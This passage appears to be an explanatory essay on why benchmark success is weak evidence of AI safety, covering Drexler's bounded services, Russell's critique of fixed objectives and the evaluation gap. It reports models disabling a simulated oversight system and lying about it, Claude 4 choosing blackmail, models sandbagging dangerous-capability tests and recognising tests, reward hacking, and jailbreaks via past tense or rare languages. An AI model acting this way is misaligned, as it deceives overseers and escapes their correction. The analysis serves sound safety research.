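If an interruption takes 5 cents' worth of the user's time and a wrong payment costs $200, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error is above one in 4,000. If a wrong song causes 10 cents' worth of annoyance, the agent should ask only when the chance is above one half. A single error rate therefore can't be acceptable for both tasks. The rule also requires a reliable estimate of *p*, the chance of an error, which recognisers may not provide, especially in noise.

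An agent also encounters text from people who want it to fail. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions on a web page or in a database, and an agent that reads them may carry them out. The average error on ordinary inputs does not show how a system handles inputs designed to defeat it, such as these hidden instructions or the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers.

Average scores can mislead even when no agent or attacker is involved. Leading models pass medical exams, but in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

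### Success at bounded tasks shows that AI will stay bounded

The engineer Eric Drexler gave the best version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single mind with goals of its own. He expected companies to build many services, each for a particular task, and to automate more and more of the work of creating new ones. Together, the services could do everything people imagine a superintelligent machine doing.

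Drexler's main example of a safe service was machine translation. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and is then finished. It might benefit from enormous knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it needs no goals about the future of the world. If developers reward both quality and efficiency, any computation it uses for something other than translating is wasted. Drexler concluded that even superhuman knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour.

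Google's neural translation system of 2016 was far better than its predecessor, but it could still only translate. Most translation systems in 2026 are general language models that developers have adapted, and they are less reliably limited to translating. In the Last Translation Benchmark, for example, most LLMs obeyed an instruction inside a text that they had to translate, while Google Translate translated the instruction. Earlier systems kept to the task because of how engineers built them, but developers now have to train models to do so and test whether they do.

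Drexler wrote that people would want AI that plans and acts in the world, and that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build. He argued that such agents would be unnecessary, but didn't claim that nobody would make them. Companies have since made many, mostly for programming and operating computers.

#### Russell's criticism of fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, who drafted the 2015 letter, doubts that a system's success at its objective is reassuring at all. He criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, explains that if the objective is wrong, a smarter machine produces worse results. Objectives are usually wrong in some respect because they leave things out, and a strong optimiser will often push those things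 to an extreme.

A made-up delivery robot shows how this can happen. Its objective is to minimise delivery time, which is 10/*v* at speed *v*. Its owner also cares about damage along the way, which costs 0.05*v*², but nobody included that in the objective. The robot always goes as fast as it can:

| Top speed | Delivery time | Damage | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
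| 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.5 |

The robot improves at every step by its own measure. The first improvement also helps the owner, so someone who saw only the first two rows would reasonably expect further progress to help. This is why a long record of improving scores is weak evidence about much stronger systems. A mild case has already occurred in machine translation, where Shy-hunyuan-MT did much better on automatic measures like those used in its training than with human judges.

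Russell also argues that a machine with a definite objective will act as if it had further goals, such as staying switched on, because it can't achieve anything when it is off. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), he expects such a machine to seek money and computing power too, because they are useful for almost any purpose. Drexler replies that this holds only for objectives that reach far into the future, so a translation system whose task ends with the last sentence would gain nothing by staying on afterwards.

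The two views are compatible. Russell describes what happens when people build machines with open-ended objectives, and Drexler explains why people don't need to build such machines. It is less clear which description fits an LLM. Training adjusts the network to lower a loss or raise a reward, but the trained network doesn't necessarily seek either. Drexler made the same point about systems trained by reward.

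Russell's remedy is a machine that is uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it lets the owner stop a bad plan, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so it does better by accepting control. A robot certain of its plan would expect no benefit from asking.

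The calculation assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one. If the owner decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth only 0.5, and the robot does better to go ahead without asking. It is also hard to infer what people want from how they behave, because they make mistakes. In chess, for example, one player usually loses, "but not on purpose", as Russell says. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) objects that a machine that doesn't know how to do its job is not safely under control. That seems too strong, because an employee who asks before doing something irreversible is easier to manage than one who never asks. But the remedy gets weaker as plans become too complicated for people to judge.

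#### From a cleaning robot to general agents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into problems that engineers could study without assuming a superintelligent machine. It illustrated five of them with a robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What the robot might do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | The objective ignores the vase |
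| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it finds no mess | The objective is easy to cheat |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone | Asking about every object takes too long |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Learning by trial and error is dangerous |
| Distribution shift | Use its office methods in a factory | The training data came from somewhere else |

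Obvious solutions can fail. For example, if engineers penalise a robot for every change to a room, the penalty also gives it an incentive to stop people from moving things.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested two learning algorithms on problems of this kind in small simulated worlds. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they failed where that reward didn't fully express what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this because nothing in the algorithms dealt with that difference. The result shows that a high reward is no sign that these problems have been solved, though it doesn't show that they are hard to solve.

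*Concrete Problems* predicted that these accidents would matter more as AI systems learned by trial and error, worked in complicated surroundings and acted with less supervision. Agents built on language models do all of this. In one laboratory experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. That instruction encourages bad behaviour, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it does show that a model can have the skills to get round supervision as a by-product of being generally useful.

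In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control, partly because agents still failed at long tasks. That reason is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has worked on whole physics projects.

Anthropic's experience is the most direct evidence against inferring safety from bounded tasks. Kutasov and colleagues explain that nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. When testers gave Claude 4 tools and a goal, it sometimes chose blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues consider several explanations and conclude that the training had mainly left a gap, in that good behaviour in conversation had not carried over to work with tools.

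### How safety tests differ from task benchmarks

A benchmark for speech or translation measures how often a system's output is right. A safety test usually has to establish something harder, such as whether a system would ever do serious damage:

| | Task benchmark | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Usually agreed | Often disputed |
| Most important cases | Typical inputs | Rare or unforeseen ones |
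| If the system can recognise the test | The score may be too high | Dangerous behaviour may stay hidden |
| If developers train on similar cases | The score may be too high | The score may be too high, and a warning sign is gone |

Kutasov and colleagues tested what happens in the last row. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then tried several kinds of training, measuring the amount of text in tokens:

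| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI refuses temptations like those in the test | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises users on the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on the test. But Anthropic also has a broader automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, while the model trained on ethical advice did best of the models compared. The advice was much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI took no action. The model therefore had to apply what it had learned to a new situation, which safety in ordinary use also requires.

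Most of the improvement seems to have come from the quality of the reasoning. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. The researchers don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and tested them mainly on small and medium-sized models.

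A released model showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike the training examples, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Similarly, language models that practised the multiple-choice format got higher exam scores, which overstated what they knew. Inflated scores are more harmful on a safety test because they can lead a developer to release a model whose faults the test would otherwise have revealed.

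The broader audit is also an imperfect standard, partly because it too relies on automated judgement. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that approximate definitions of safety will almost certainly be open to reward hacking, especially when the oversight is automated. If Anthropic trained against the audit, it would no longer be a useful independent check. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere. Even in situations like those tested, no failures in 300 independent trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1%.

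### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between AI's performance in pre-release tests and in the real world the "evaluation gap". *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a growing consensus across countries that the gap needs closing quickly. Part of this gap is familiar from the component tasks, where systems could use shortcuts to raise their multiple-choice scores without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

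One newer cause is that some models can now detect that they are being tested. While working through one set of unrealistic tasks, OpenAI's o3 wrote that they might be "a clue for a policy test". In experiments, models have also scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when given text saying that a high score would lead to restrictions. A speech recogniser that copied the errors in VoxPopuli's transcripts was also responding to features of the test, but it had no information about what the score was for. Penalising such behaviour in training reduces it but does not eliminate it, and can produce models whose outputs get past the monitoring.

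Some faults don't affect benchmark scores. In one study, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company that relied on those scores would have seen no reason to delay releasing the warmer version.

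Testers also can't try everything that users will. Putting a harmful request in the past tense, or writing it in a language rare in the training data, got past some models' safeguards, although a person would regard it as the same request. A developer can add both tricks to the next test, but that does little to reveal others nobody has thought of, so Bengio and colleagues also discuss trials in restricted settings and monitoring after release.

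Kutasov and colleagues could interpret their results because they knew which models had been trained on cases like those in the test. An outsider, such as a regulator, who saw two scores of 1% but not the training data would have had no way to tell that one method worked more broadly than the other.
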